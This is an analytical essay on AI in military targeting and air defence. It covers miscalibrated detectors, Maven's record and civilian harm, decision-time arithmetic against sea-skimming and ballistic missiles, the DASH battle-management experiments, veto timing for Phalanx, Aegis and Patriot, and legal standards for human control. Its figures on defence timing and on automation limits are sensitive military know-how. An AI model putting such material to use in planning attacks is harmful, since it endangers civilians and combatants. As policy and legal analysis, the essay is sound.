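A confidence score can help people decide which alerts to check only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 90% are correct. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Raising the cut-off for alerts to 80% would have helped little, because the wrong detections also had high scores.

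That was one experimental system, so it does not show how common the fault is. But a score can mislead even when the images look just like those in the tests. If engineers tested the detector from the quiet day, with its 95% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate, on equal numbers of threats and harmless objects, 99% of its alerts would be right. They might reasonably set the software to show "99%" beside each alert, although the correct figure on the quiet day would be 16%.

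Engineers can adjust the scores by comparing them with results from the place where the software will run. This again requires new labelled images, and they have to repeat the work when the base rate changes.

### People also miss things

Without automated detection, the job often falls to tired people, who also miss things. In one case that Bateman and Manson discuss, five people spent all day watching drone video and still missed a lot. In another, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a planned drone strike. When Maven's developers ran the same video through the software, it detected the man in less than a second. That result comes from a single clip, and the account doesn't include how many false detections the software made.

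Maven won over some of its early critics in the same way. The analysts in Somalia stopped using it at first. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and Manson told Hendrix that it picked up "everything". Then, during a live raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

Without automated detection, many satellite images would never be examined. In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. For most of those images, a detector that makes mistakes should be compared with no review at all.

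Some supporters make stronger claims. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed the delay in fielding the software for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Another said that an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a case where American forces fired on their own side. Neither claim can be tested. In Kabul, American forces had followed the car for hours and mistaken its driver for a militant, an error that software for labeling cars and people would not necessarily have corrected.

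Better detection can expose more people to mistakes of this kind. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the men would have been safer had the software missed it.

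In *Maven's dawn*, a version of the same investigation for Airwars, Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was deployed there, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes that used the software is classified, and harm can rise for other reasons, such as a faster campaign. The finding counts against claims that Maven made strikes safer, though it doesn't show that Maven's errors caused the deaths.

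### Which errors a check can catch

Anyone who sees the original picture can reject some false alarms in a second or two. Maven's early models, for example, labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, trees as people and rocks as buildings. An image altered to fool the software may also look ordinary to a person.

The display has to leave the evidence visible, though. Maven's early users debated whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which could hide whatever he was carrying on his shoulder. GZERO Media (2026) recounts that an army artillery officer whom Manson interviewed found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the software had flagged each target. Without the reasons, he could judge only whether the picture looked plausible.

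Other mistakes are not visible on the screen. A good decoy looks real to an analyst too. A truck full of farm workers may look like a truck full of fighters, and a school may look like the barracks it replaced. To catch such mistakes, the analyst needs another source, such as a second kind of sensor, a recent report or someone who knows the area, and consulting one usually takes longer than looking at a screen.

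The quiet day's 119 alerts show how much the source of the check matters. If an analyst reviews them and judges 84% of the pictures correctly, whether or not they show a threat, he will accept 16 of the 19 real threats and 16 of the 100 false alarms. Half of the alerts he passes on will be wrong, which is much better than the original 84% but still a poor basis for an attack, and he will have rejected three real threats. If a second sensor with the same error rates as the first checks the alerts instead, it will confirm 18 real threats and about one false alarm, so about 95% of the alerts it confirms will be right.

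Both results assume that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. Fog that misled the software may also mislead the analyst, who would then remove fewer errors than these results imply. He will remove more if the software's errors are easy for a person to spot, such as mistaking clouds for buses.

Reviewing alerts cannot reveal a threat that the software never flagged. The software misses one threat on the quiet day and 100 in the raid. To find them, someone would have to search the unflagged objects, which is the work that automation was supposed to remove.

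At one minute each, one analyst could review the quiet day's alerts in two hours. Reviewing the raid's 1,980 alerts would take 33 hours, but it would matter less because 96% of them are right. Checking is therefore easiest when it is most useful, as long as the crew knows whether a raid is under way. However, any of the raid's 80 false alarms could be an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and nobody would have time to look for it.

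## How much time a commander has to decide

The time a crew has to look for such a mistake follows from a few distances and speeds. The decision window opens when software confirms a track. It closes at the last moment when the crew can launch an interceptor and still hit the threat at a safe distance. For a threat that flies straight at its target at a steady speed, the formula is:

decision window = (*D* − *I*) ÷ *v* − *t* − *I* ÷ *u*

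*D* is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, and *I* is the shortest distance at which an intercept is still useful. The threat's speed is *v*, the time needed to form a track is *t*, and the interceptor's average speed is *u*.

### A missile just above the waves

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a ship's radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is 27.6 kilometres. Suppose the crew has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, its interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and forming a track takes six seconds:

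| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75 s | 25 s |
| Forming a track | −6 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | −7 s | −7 s |
| Time left to decide | 62 s | 12 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time a commander has to decide to a fifth, because tracking and interception take 13 seconds at either speed. At about 1,700 metres per second, or five times the speed of sound, those 13 seconds leave no time for a decision.

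Military Wiki's *Sea skimming* lists 25 to 60 seconds of warning against sea-skimming missiles. This is the total time before impact, so a commander has less than that to decide. The fastest low-flying missiles may arrive as little as 10 seconds after they cross the horizon, according to a US Navy text quoted in Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast*. In that example, the ship could not stop the missile even if its crew decided instantly.

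Twelve seconds is also only enough time for one attempt. Checking whether the first interceptors have hit takes two seconds. To do that and still have time to fire again, the crew has to make the first intercept farther out, so it has to launch earlier. That cuts the window against the slower missile from 62 seconds to 49. Against the faster one, there is no time for a second attempt even if the crew fires as soon as the track appears. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) gives each simulated interceptor a 70% chance of hitting and lets the crew fire two at a time. One pair would then stop the missile 91% of the time and two pairs 99%, if one miss does not make another more likely.

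Raising the radar gives the crew more time here than speeding up the software. Cutting the tracking time from six seconds to three adds three seconds against either missile. Raising the radar from 20 metres to 40 adds about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. A powerful enough radar on a helicopter at 500 metres could detect either missile from about 100 kilometres away, which would leave the crew about five minutes against the slower one or a minute and a half against the faster one.

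Engineers often allow very little time for thought in their calculations. In a textbook example in *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman assume 10 seconds between detecting a missile and launching an interceptor. A missile travelling at the speed of sound comes 3.4 kilometres closer in that time. If forming the track takes six of those seconds, a person has four left to decide. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed a reaction time of eight seconds for a hypothetical air defence system.

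### Drones and ballistic missiles

A slow threat can also leave little time if the radar detects it late. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres per second. If the ship's radar detected it at 27.6 kilometres, the crew would have more than seven minutes. But a small drone reflects little radar energy, so the radar may not detect it until it is five kilometres away. If a gun has to hit it before it comes within one kilometre, the crew then has just over a minute.

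The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have attacked ships with drones that can fly up to 1,100 miles, according to *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Rev's record of a 2024 60 Minutes broadcast. Flying that far at 180 kilometres per hour would take almost ten hours, so a sensor near the launch site could give far more warning than one on the ship.

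Houthi ballistic missiles can reach ships about 300 miles away. Admiral Cooper said in a broadcast that they travel at about 3,000 miles per hour. At that speed, they would cover 300 miles in six minutes. Commander Justin Smith, who captained the destroyer USS Mason, said that his ship could see one "anywhere from one to two minutes out" and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. These are officers' estimates. The rest of the minute or two presumably goes to tracking the missile, predicting where it will land and flying an interceptor to it. Task & Purpose reports that on another destroyer, the USS Carney, one of the first questions was whether the missile was inbound at all.

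Crews also got more warning without better radar by watching for surveillance drones. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told 60 Minutes that his ships would detect a drone and come under missile attack five or ten minutes later. The crews concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. Detecting one therefore gives a crew at least five minutes, compared with the captain's 15 seconds, to call people to their posts and check which aircraft nearby are civilian, though the crew still has to identify the missile when it comes.

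### What a person has to do

Noticing an alert takes very little of this time. The soldiers at the simulated checkpoint took little more than a second to notice and report a civilian, but they had only one way to report him, and choosing between several responses takes longer.

Under Hick's law, a result from psychology, reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so each doubling adds about the same amount of time. In the original experiments, which used up to ten alternatives, a doubling added roughly a fifth of a second. One explanation is that people rule out about half of the remaining options at a time, so twice as many options need one more round. Liu, Gori and colleagues argue in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* that designers are wrong to cite the law as a reason to show fewer options. The law would favour one menu of eight over three successive menus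 of two, because each extra menu adds a fixed delay.

Hick's law covers quick choices between familiar responses, but a commander comparing plans has to read each one, so the time needed grows in proportion to the number of plans. At 30 seconds per plan, ten plans take five minutes and 300 take two and a half hours.

Understanding an alert also depends on what else is happening. A fleet's watch officer may have more than 100 aircraft to follow, according to Dennehy (1994). Reviewing 100 aircraft every ten minutes would leave him six seconds for each. Ozkan and colleagues summarise a US Navy study of decisions under stress, in which crews mixed up track numbers and stuck to their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

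Checking a second source could use up most of the shorter window. Just playing one of Zvook's recordings takes nine seconds. If the crew instead radios an unidentified aircraft, it has to wait for an answer and may not get one.

Several people usually have to act in turn. Ozkan and colleagues' simulation of the control room on an Aegis cruiser has 11 roles, including a radar operator, an identification supervisor and the officer who releases weapons. Experts with five to fifteen years in naval air defence suggested that each decision should take up to 10 seconds for an "aggressive" officer, 20 for a "balanced" one and 30 for a "cautious" one, with every time up to the maximum equally likely. Three balanced officers deciding one after another would need at most 60 seconds, so they would always finish in time against the slower missile in the example above. Against the faster one, they would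 finish within 12 seconds only about 4% of the time. The experts' figures are estimates, but they show why navies want systems that can fire without approval. *Establishing Human Performance (Decision Making) and Natural Environment Consistency* (Blake and Hummel, 2004) reports that most ship self-defence systems could already run in a fully automated mode.

A crew can also fail with more time than that. In 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Station HYPO, a naval history blog, reconstructs the two minutes between the first launch and the impact. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. A minute later, the crew was radioing the jet and preparing the ship's defences, with the last-resort gun on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the ship's weapons officer, and the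 missile hit seconds later. Deciding faster would not have been enough, because the officer did not know a missile was coming.

### Who uses the saved time

For a given threat, faster or earlier detection always lengthens the window, because it either increases *D* in the formula or reduces *t*. So if people have less time for judgement after a force installs better software, something else must have changed.

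In target selection, the other change is usually in the workload. Suppose 12 people work an eight-hour day, which gives them 96 hours of labour. Finding a target takes six hours of work and checking it takes two, so they complete 12 targets a day. Then software cuts the work of finding a target to one hour. The headquarters can use the saving in several ways:

| What the headquarters does | Targets | Staff | Length of shift | Checking per target |
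|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 12 | 12 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Keeps the same workload | 12 | 12 | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Raises the number of targets | 32 | 12 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Raises it further | 64 | 12 | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| Cuts the staff | 12 | 4 | 8 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Demands the same list sooner | 12 | 12 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The headquarters can attack 32 targets a day instead of 12 and still check each one as carefully as before. Checks become less careful only if the headquarters takes on more targets than the time saved by the software allows. Even at 32 targets, though, if the checks missed the same share of errors, the number of mistaken attacks would rise in proportion to the number of targets.

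The ship's captain has no such options, because the enemy decides how many missiles to fire and how fast they fly. If the enemy replaces its 300-metre-per-second missiles with ones that fly at 900 metres per second, the ship must detect them at 73 kilometres to give the captain the same 62 seconds. That would require a radar about 240 metres above the sea, far higher than any mast. Even with better detection, the captain may therefore have less time than before, though more than he would have without it.

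Some time pressure is partly imposed and partly chosen. A mobile missile launcher may stop only long enough to prepare and fire, so the enemy sets the deadline for hitting it. But the commander decides whether to try, and can refuse when there is no time to check that the vehicle is a launcher. Pressure a commander chooses can also feel imposed to subordinates. An analyst who has to clear 64 targets by evening cannot slow down, although the general who set the number could reduce it.

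### The case for deciding faster

Military writers often describe combat as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed this cycle, which soldiers call the OODA loop. Blake and Hummel match the steps to a general model of human decision-making, in which a person receives cues, interprets them with the help of memory, chooses a response and carries it out. Marines on the ground take their cues directly from their surroundings, but a ship's operators get theirs from displays, so a wrong label on a display can mislead them from the first step.

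A force that completes the cycle sooner can act before its opponent has responded to the last move. Suppose an enemy convoy moves every 20 minutes. A headquarters that needs 30 minutes to complete the cycle will keep hitting empty ground, while one that needs ten can hit the convoy. Cutting the cycle from ten minutes to five would add little against that convoy, and the five minutes might be better used to check the target.

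Planners call the benefit "decision advantage". Convery (2024) makes the case for it in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, first published in 2021 by MITRE, a US research organisation. He argues that because hypersonic missiles can hit distant targets within minutes, commanders need intelligence much sooner, and analysts who work at the old pace will become a "choke point". He cites an Army test in 2020 in which AI cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The software found and located the target, and a person then had at most 20 seconds to approve the shot. Convery acknowledges that this was a single test engagement.

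He also concedes that faster collection can overwhelm analysts with data, and that most leaders would reject a strike without human review. To build trust, he proposes that analysts compare the software's results with their own in peacetime. As the software proved reliable, they would have less need to question it. Critics would see automation bias in that reduced scrutiny. The software would also have been tested only in peacetime conditions, and accuracy can collapse in a new place, as Maven's results in Ukraine and the Philippines showed.

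Other advocates want to speed up the work around the decision. The two Scale AI employees who wrote for the Modern War Institute imagine two armies that have lost much of their strength in a night battle. A commander decides which leaders and units to combine into a new battalion. Software then handles the personnel, medical and supply records, which cuts the time needed to form the battalion from eight hours to one without reducing the commander's time to think.

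Convery's argument is more persuasive when both sides use AI. He writes that neither commander can then slow the fighting alone, so each will have to trust machines to some degree. Critics such as Mackiewicz see the loss of time to decide as a danger in itself. The two views also differ on what usually limits a commander. Faster software helps if information arrives late, but if the information is wrong or ambiguous, deciding faster mainly produces mistakes sooner.

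### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested part of the argument for speed in a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. During each one, teams from several companies and one from the military write software. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then try it in simulated combat. The tools recommend responses to threats but do not detect the threats. The Air Force describes the tools only as AI and has not named the companies, so the tools may have used both learned models and written rules.

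| Experiment | Task | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with software | Similar for software and people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Similar overall, but about 30% of one tool's recommendations were not valid |
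| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up a complete course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which battle managers worked through a scenario without the new software and then faced similar but not identical scenarios with it. They handled more than twice as many problems with the software. But they had already practised by then, and some of the improvement may have come from that. Giving half of the participants the software first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

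Accounts of the second experiment differ on how much faster the machines were. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, told DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that they made recommendations 16 times faster. The times in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, give a figure of 120 times. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from the same times by counting plans per minute. One participant told DefenseScoop that the task took his crew about ten minutes without AI. These figures probably measure different things, but they all show that AI produced options much faster.

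Software can produce options faster than a person can check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At about 300 solutions per problem, a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem. The software ranked its suggestions so that nobody had to read them all, but users then also relied on the ranking.

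The errors were hard to spot. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports Claude's example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager who knows the weapon and the forecast can catch that error, but a quick look at the plan may not be enough. Claude said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and that two weeks was too short to build in proper safeguards. The Department of War reported that a single change to one tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

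In the third experiment, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as those of the American, Canadian and British participants, according to the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). But this compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. Ohlund described other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and one hour to solve them. Data on real weapons is classified, so the participants had to use substitutes. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use it.

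The simulations in the DASH series could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The third experiment was therefore a weak test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after the second. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (confident output with no basis in the data). One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

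None of the tools was ready for operational use. Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 took 40 minutes in total, cutting this step from 19 minutes to 1 would shorten the whole process from 59 minutes to 41.

The Air Force has continued the series in 2026 but has not published comparable numbers. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that Ohlund said a larger experiment in May showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed", but that the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment but gives no times or error rates. In that article, Ohlund says future tests will go beyond reaction time and present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

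The published results show how quickly people and software produce options and how many of those options would work, but not how long people spent examining each recommendation or how many bad ones they rejected. The organisers could plant faulty plans among the good ones and count how many the battle managers catch, with and without a deadline.

People involved in the series have different hopes for the time saved. After the second experiment, Ohlund said that the software's output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". After the third, Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force said that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

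## Human approval, supervision and authority given in advance

A crew with 12 seconds to stop a missile has no time to discuss whether to fire. Armed forces therefore make part of the decision earlier, when they choose how a weapon will operate and what it may fire at.

### What happens if nobody acts

A weapon with a human in the loop fires only if a person approves, while a weapon with a human on the loop fires unless a person vetoes it. Commanders can combine either arrangement with authority given in advance, which allows a crew member or the weapon itself to fire at anything that meets the commanders' conditions.

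American air defence units have three standing orders of this kind. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or when specifically ordered to.

Commanders can add narrower limits. A captain who expects sea-skimming missiles might allow automatic fire for the next 30 minutes, within 20 kilometres of the ship, at objects flying below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, with at most four interceptors. The area can leave out a nearby air route, and the time limit keeps the permission from outlasting the raid. The height and speed limits exclude airliners in normal flight. The cap on interceptors limits the damage if the rule is wrong, but if eight missiles come, the crew has to renew the permission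 during the attack.

The choice between approval and a veto matters most when time runs out. Suppose a mistaken shot would kill 300 people in an airliner, a missile that gets through would kill 300 sailors, and every shot hits. Firing then leads to fewer deaths on average than holding fire if the track is more likely to be a missile than an airliner. In the earlier detector example, 96% of alerts were right during a mass raid, so firing by default would save lives. That setting could become wrong within an hour if the raid ended. On the quiet day only 16% of alerts were right, and firing by default would kill about five times as many people as it saved. If the missile would kill 30 sailors instead of 300, the crew would have to be at least 91% sure the track was a missile before firing.

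### What the crews of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can do

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, named Aegis and Phalanx as examples of autonomy that the US military had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Phalanx, like the other two systems, works mainly from written rules.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second at missiles in the last few kilometres before they reach a ship. In manual mode, it tracks the target and recommends firing, and an operator presses the button to fire. In automatic mode, it opens fire when a track meets its rules on speed, distance and whether the object could hit the ship. The gun does not use identification friend or foe (IFF). The operator can adjust the speed limits beforehand and can order the gun to hold fire.

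Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes four settings of the Aegis naval weapon system in his book *Army of None* (2018). In "Manual", people control each engagement directly. "Semi-Auto" and "Auto SM" automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship fires. In "Auto-Special", the ship fires at any track that meets the crew's conditions unless someone intervenes. The crew writes these conditions in advance, can switch them on and off, and can block all launches with a key.

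In Patriot's semiautomatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches by itself, and the operator can change a track's identity or stop an engagement. American doctrine has two orders for stopping an engagement. "Cease engagement" ends the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to keep those missiles from hitting, if technically possible. Even with these controls, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

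### How long a veto needs

To stop a mistaken attack, an operator has to notice what the system is doing, understand that it is wrong, and act. If these steps take longer than the time available, the operator has the authority to veto the attack but cannot do so in time.

Suppose an operator needs one second to notice an engagement, five to check the object's height, speed and IFF reply, and one to press the veto button. The veto then takes seven seconds. If the operator spends 20 seconds on a radio call or a second sensor instead of the five-second check, it takes 22.

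The time available for a human decision depends on the weapon. Suppose a gun like Phalanx starts tracking at six kilometres and opens fire at two. Suppose also that the ship from the previous section launches an interceptor as soon as it confirms a track, and that the crew can destroy the interceptor any time before it hits.

| Weapon and speed of the object | Time in which a veto works | Quick look (7 s) | Second source (22 s) |
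|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, 900 m/s | 4 s | Too late | Too late |
| Gun, 300 m/s | 13 s | In time | Too late |
| Interceptor, 900 m/s | 14 s | In time | Too late |
| Interceptor, 300 m/s | 26 s | In time | In time |

In this example, the crew can veto the interceptor only by destroying it in flight. Engineers could program a pause before launch, but a ten-second pause would use up most of the 12 seconds available against the faster missile.

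The estimates also assume that the operator is watching the right track. If four objects arrived together, a quick look at each would take 28 seconds in total, longer than any time in the table. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, list other reasons why a person in or on the loop may have no real control. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may trust it too much. Sometimes, as in high-frequency trading, nobody could act fast enough.

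A veto is more useful when an object stays in view for a long time. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second takes 20 minutes to arrive after a radar first tracks it 300 kilometres away. The system's crew can identify it and mark it as civilian long before the system would fire. Supervision in such cases mostly means keeping the identities on the display correct. A veto helps much less when a friendly helicopter suddenly rises from behind a hill.

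### Deciding beforehand

A commander who sets limits the day before an attack can consult lawyers, pilots and intelligence staff. Staff can test the proposed rule on a month of recorded air traffic and count how many civilian aircraft would have met it. Nobody can do any of this in 12 seconds, so limits that a commander chose calmly may reflect better judgement than an approval given under fire.

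Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example from aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they would. The flight manual tells them to try to stay out of the loop but to monitor the launch closely, and they remain responsible for the aircraft. The comparison with combat is limited because catapult launches are much alike and no enemy is trying to mislead the computer.

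Approval given under fire can be mistaken. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He gave permission to fire, his men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos still wants people to make such decisions. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped him, but he opposes letting it decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a simple limit on target type can't distinguish these cases. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. In these places, limits on height, speed and area also exclude most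 civilians.

Limits set in advance work only while events resemble what the people who set them expected. An airliner with engine trouble may descend towards the sea, or a friendly jet may return low and fast with a broken transponder. An enemy who learns the captain's altitude limit can fly above it, at 60 metres instead of 40. Someone then has to notice that the limits no longer fit and intervene within a few seconds, and that shortage of time was the reason for setting limits in advance.

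Learned models make it harder to set good limits. A crew can work out which aircraft would meet a written rule about height and speed, but not which objects a model will mistake for a rocket launcher. Wood and Rebera point out that users cannot choose limits that exclude an opaque system's errors if they do not know what those errors may be. Limits on area, time and number still help, because they contain the damage whatever the model gets wrong. Wood and Rebera also argue that some judgement cannot be turned into rules. A system might correctly identify an enemy soldier whom a force may lawfully attack, yet miss a moral reason to spare him.

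### Two standards of human control

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. It has no single definition, but most versions require that a person understands the weapon and the situation, can act in time and is answerable for the result. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract version in 2018. It requires that the weapon respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as the presence of civilians, and that the outcome be traceable to someone who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility.

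The American standard, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kahn writes that the United States chose this wording to cover the whole range of military AI. A person can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and how to use the weapon, and need not control each shot manually.

For the ship with 12 seconds, whether control is meaningful depends on what counts as one attack. If each launch is an attack, the person approving it has time for a quick look but not to check a second source, which is weak control at best. If the whole half hour of automatic defence is one attack, control could be meaningful, because the captain knew the area, chose the limits and can answer for them, provided that the captain also understood the rules and someone could switch the system off. The American standard is easier to meet,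 because the captain can exercise all the judgement it requires before the missile appears.

The second case is the 2020 Army test that Convery cites, in which a person had at most 20 seconds to approve a shot. Having a human in the loop does not by itself make the control meaningful. The approval could be a real decision if staff had checked the target that morning and needed the 20 seconds only to confirm that it had not moved. A person seeing the target for the first time would have had time to look at the picture but not to consult a second source, and could easily have approved a shot because of a decoy or an outdated database entry.

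The American standard is unclear on this point because the directive sets no minimum time for a decision. The directive also exempts from its special senior review weapons that attack only targets selected by a person. An attack drone that chose its own targets under a human veto would normally need that review, while one that relied on hurried approvals would not. Kahn's warning that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security applies to this exemption too.

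### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from this review if they protect crewed bases, vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and do not select people as targets. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit this description when they defend in automatic mode. The 2012 version of the directive already allowed this kind of local defence. The exemption also covers networked defences whose launchers are away from what they protect. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, even if the attack is not time-critical.

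The exemptions remove only the senior review. The military must still test these weapons against an enemy who adapts, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engagements must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot meet those limits, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

The directive does not ban certain kinds of weapons, though Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, even inside the Pentagon, that it does. A weapon that selected people as targets would fall outside the exemption for local defence, but senior officials could approve it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which also uses armed drones. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews, according to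 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have little evidence of how strict the reviews are.

Besides the 90-day update, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a yearly review of the directive. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would protect American and allied troops if the changes shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version.

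Congress may set its own rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

### The duty to verify a target

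Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. These duties apply to defensive fire too, because the protocol counts it as an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

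Many governments define "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Very little is feasible in the last 12 seconds before a missile arrives, but the crew can do much before then, such as studying airline timetables, listening to civilian radio channels and labelling known traffic.

Lawyers disagree about cases in which the attacker creates the time pressure. On the permissive view, speed has military value, so the pace of a campaign is one of the circumstances that determine which precautions are feasible. An officer who has 20 seconds can be expected to do only what is possible in that time. On the stricter view, a commander cannot create a shortage of time and then use it as an excuse. If a headquarters could have spent two hours checking a target but chose to spend 30 minutes so that it could attack more targets,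 the longer check was feasible.

The stricter view seems to fit the protocol better, because the duty falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took a similar approach in its report on NATO's 1999 bombing. It called the duty "high but not absolute" and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets, which places part of the duty well before the final approval. The report was advice, not a judgment, and it did not address decisions made at a pace set by software.

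Even the stricter view permits haste in some cases. A commander who skips a check to hit a rocket launcher before it fires can cite the people its rockets would have killed. It is harder to justify skipping the same check on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, just to reach a daily total. The dispute has become more pressing since the American strike on the school in Minab.

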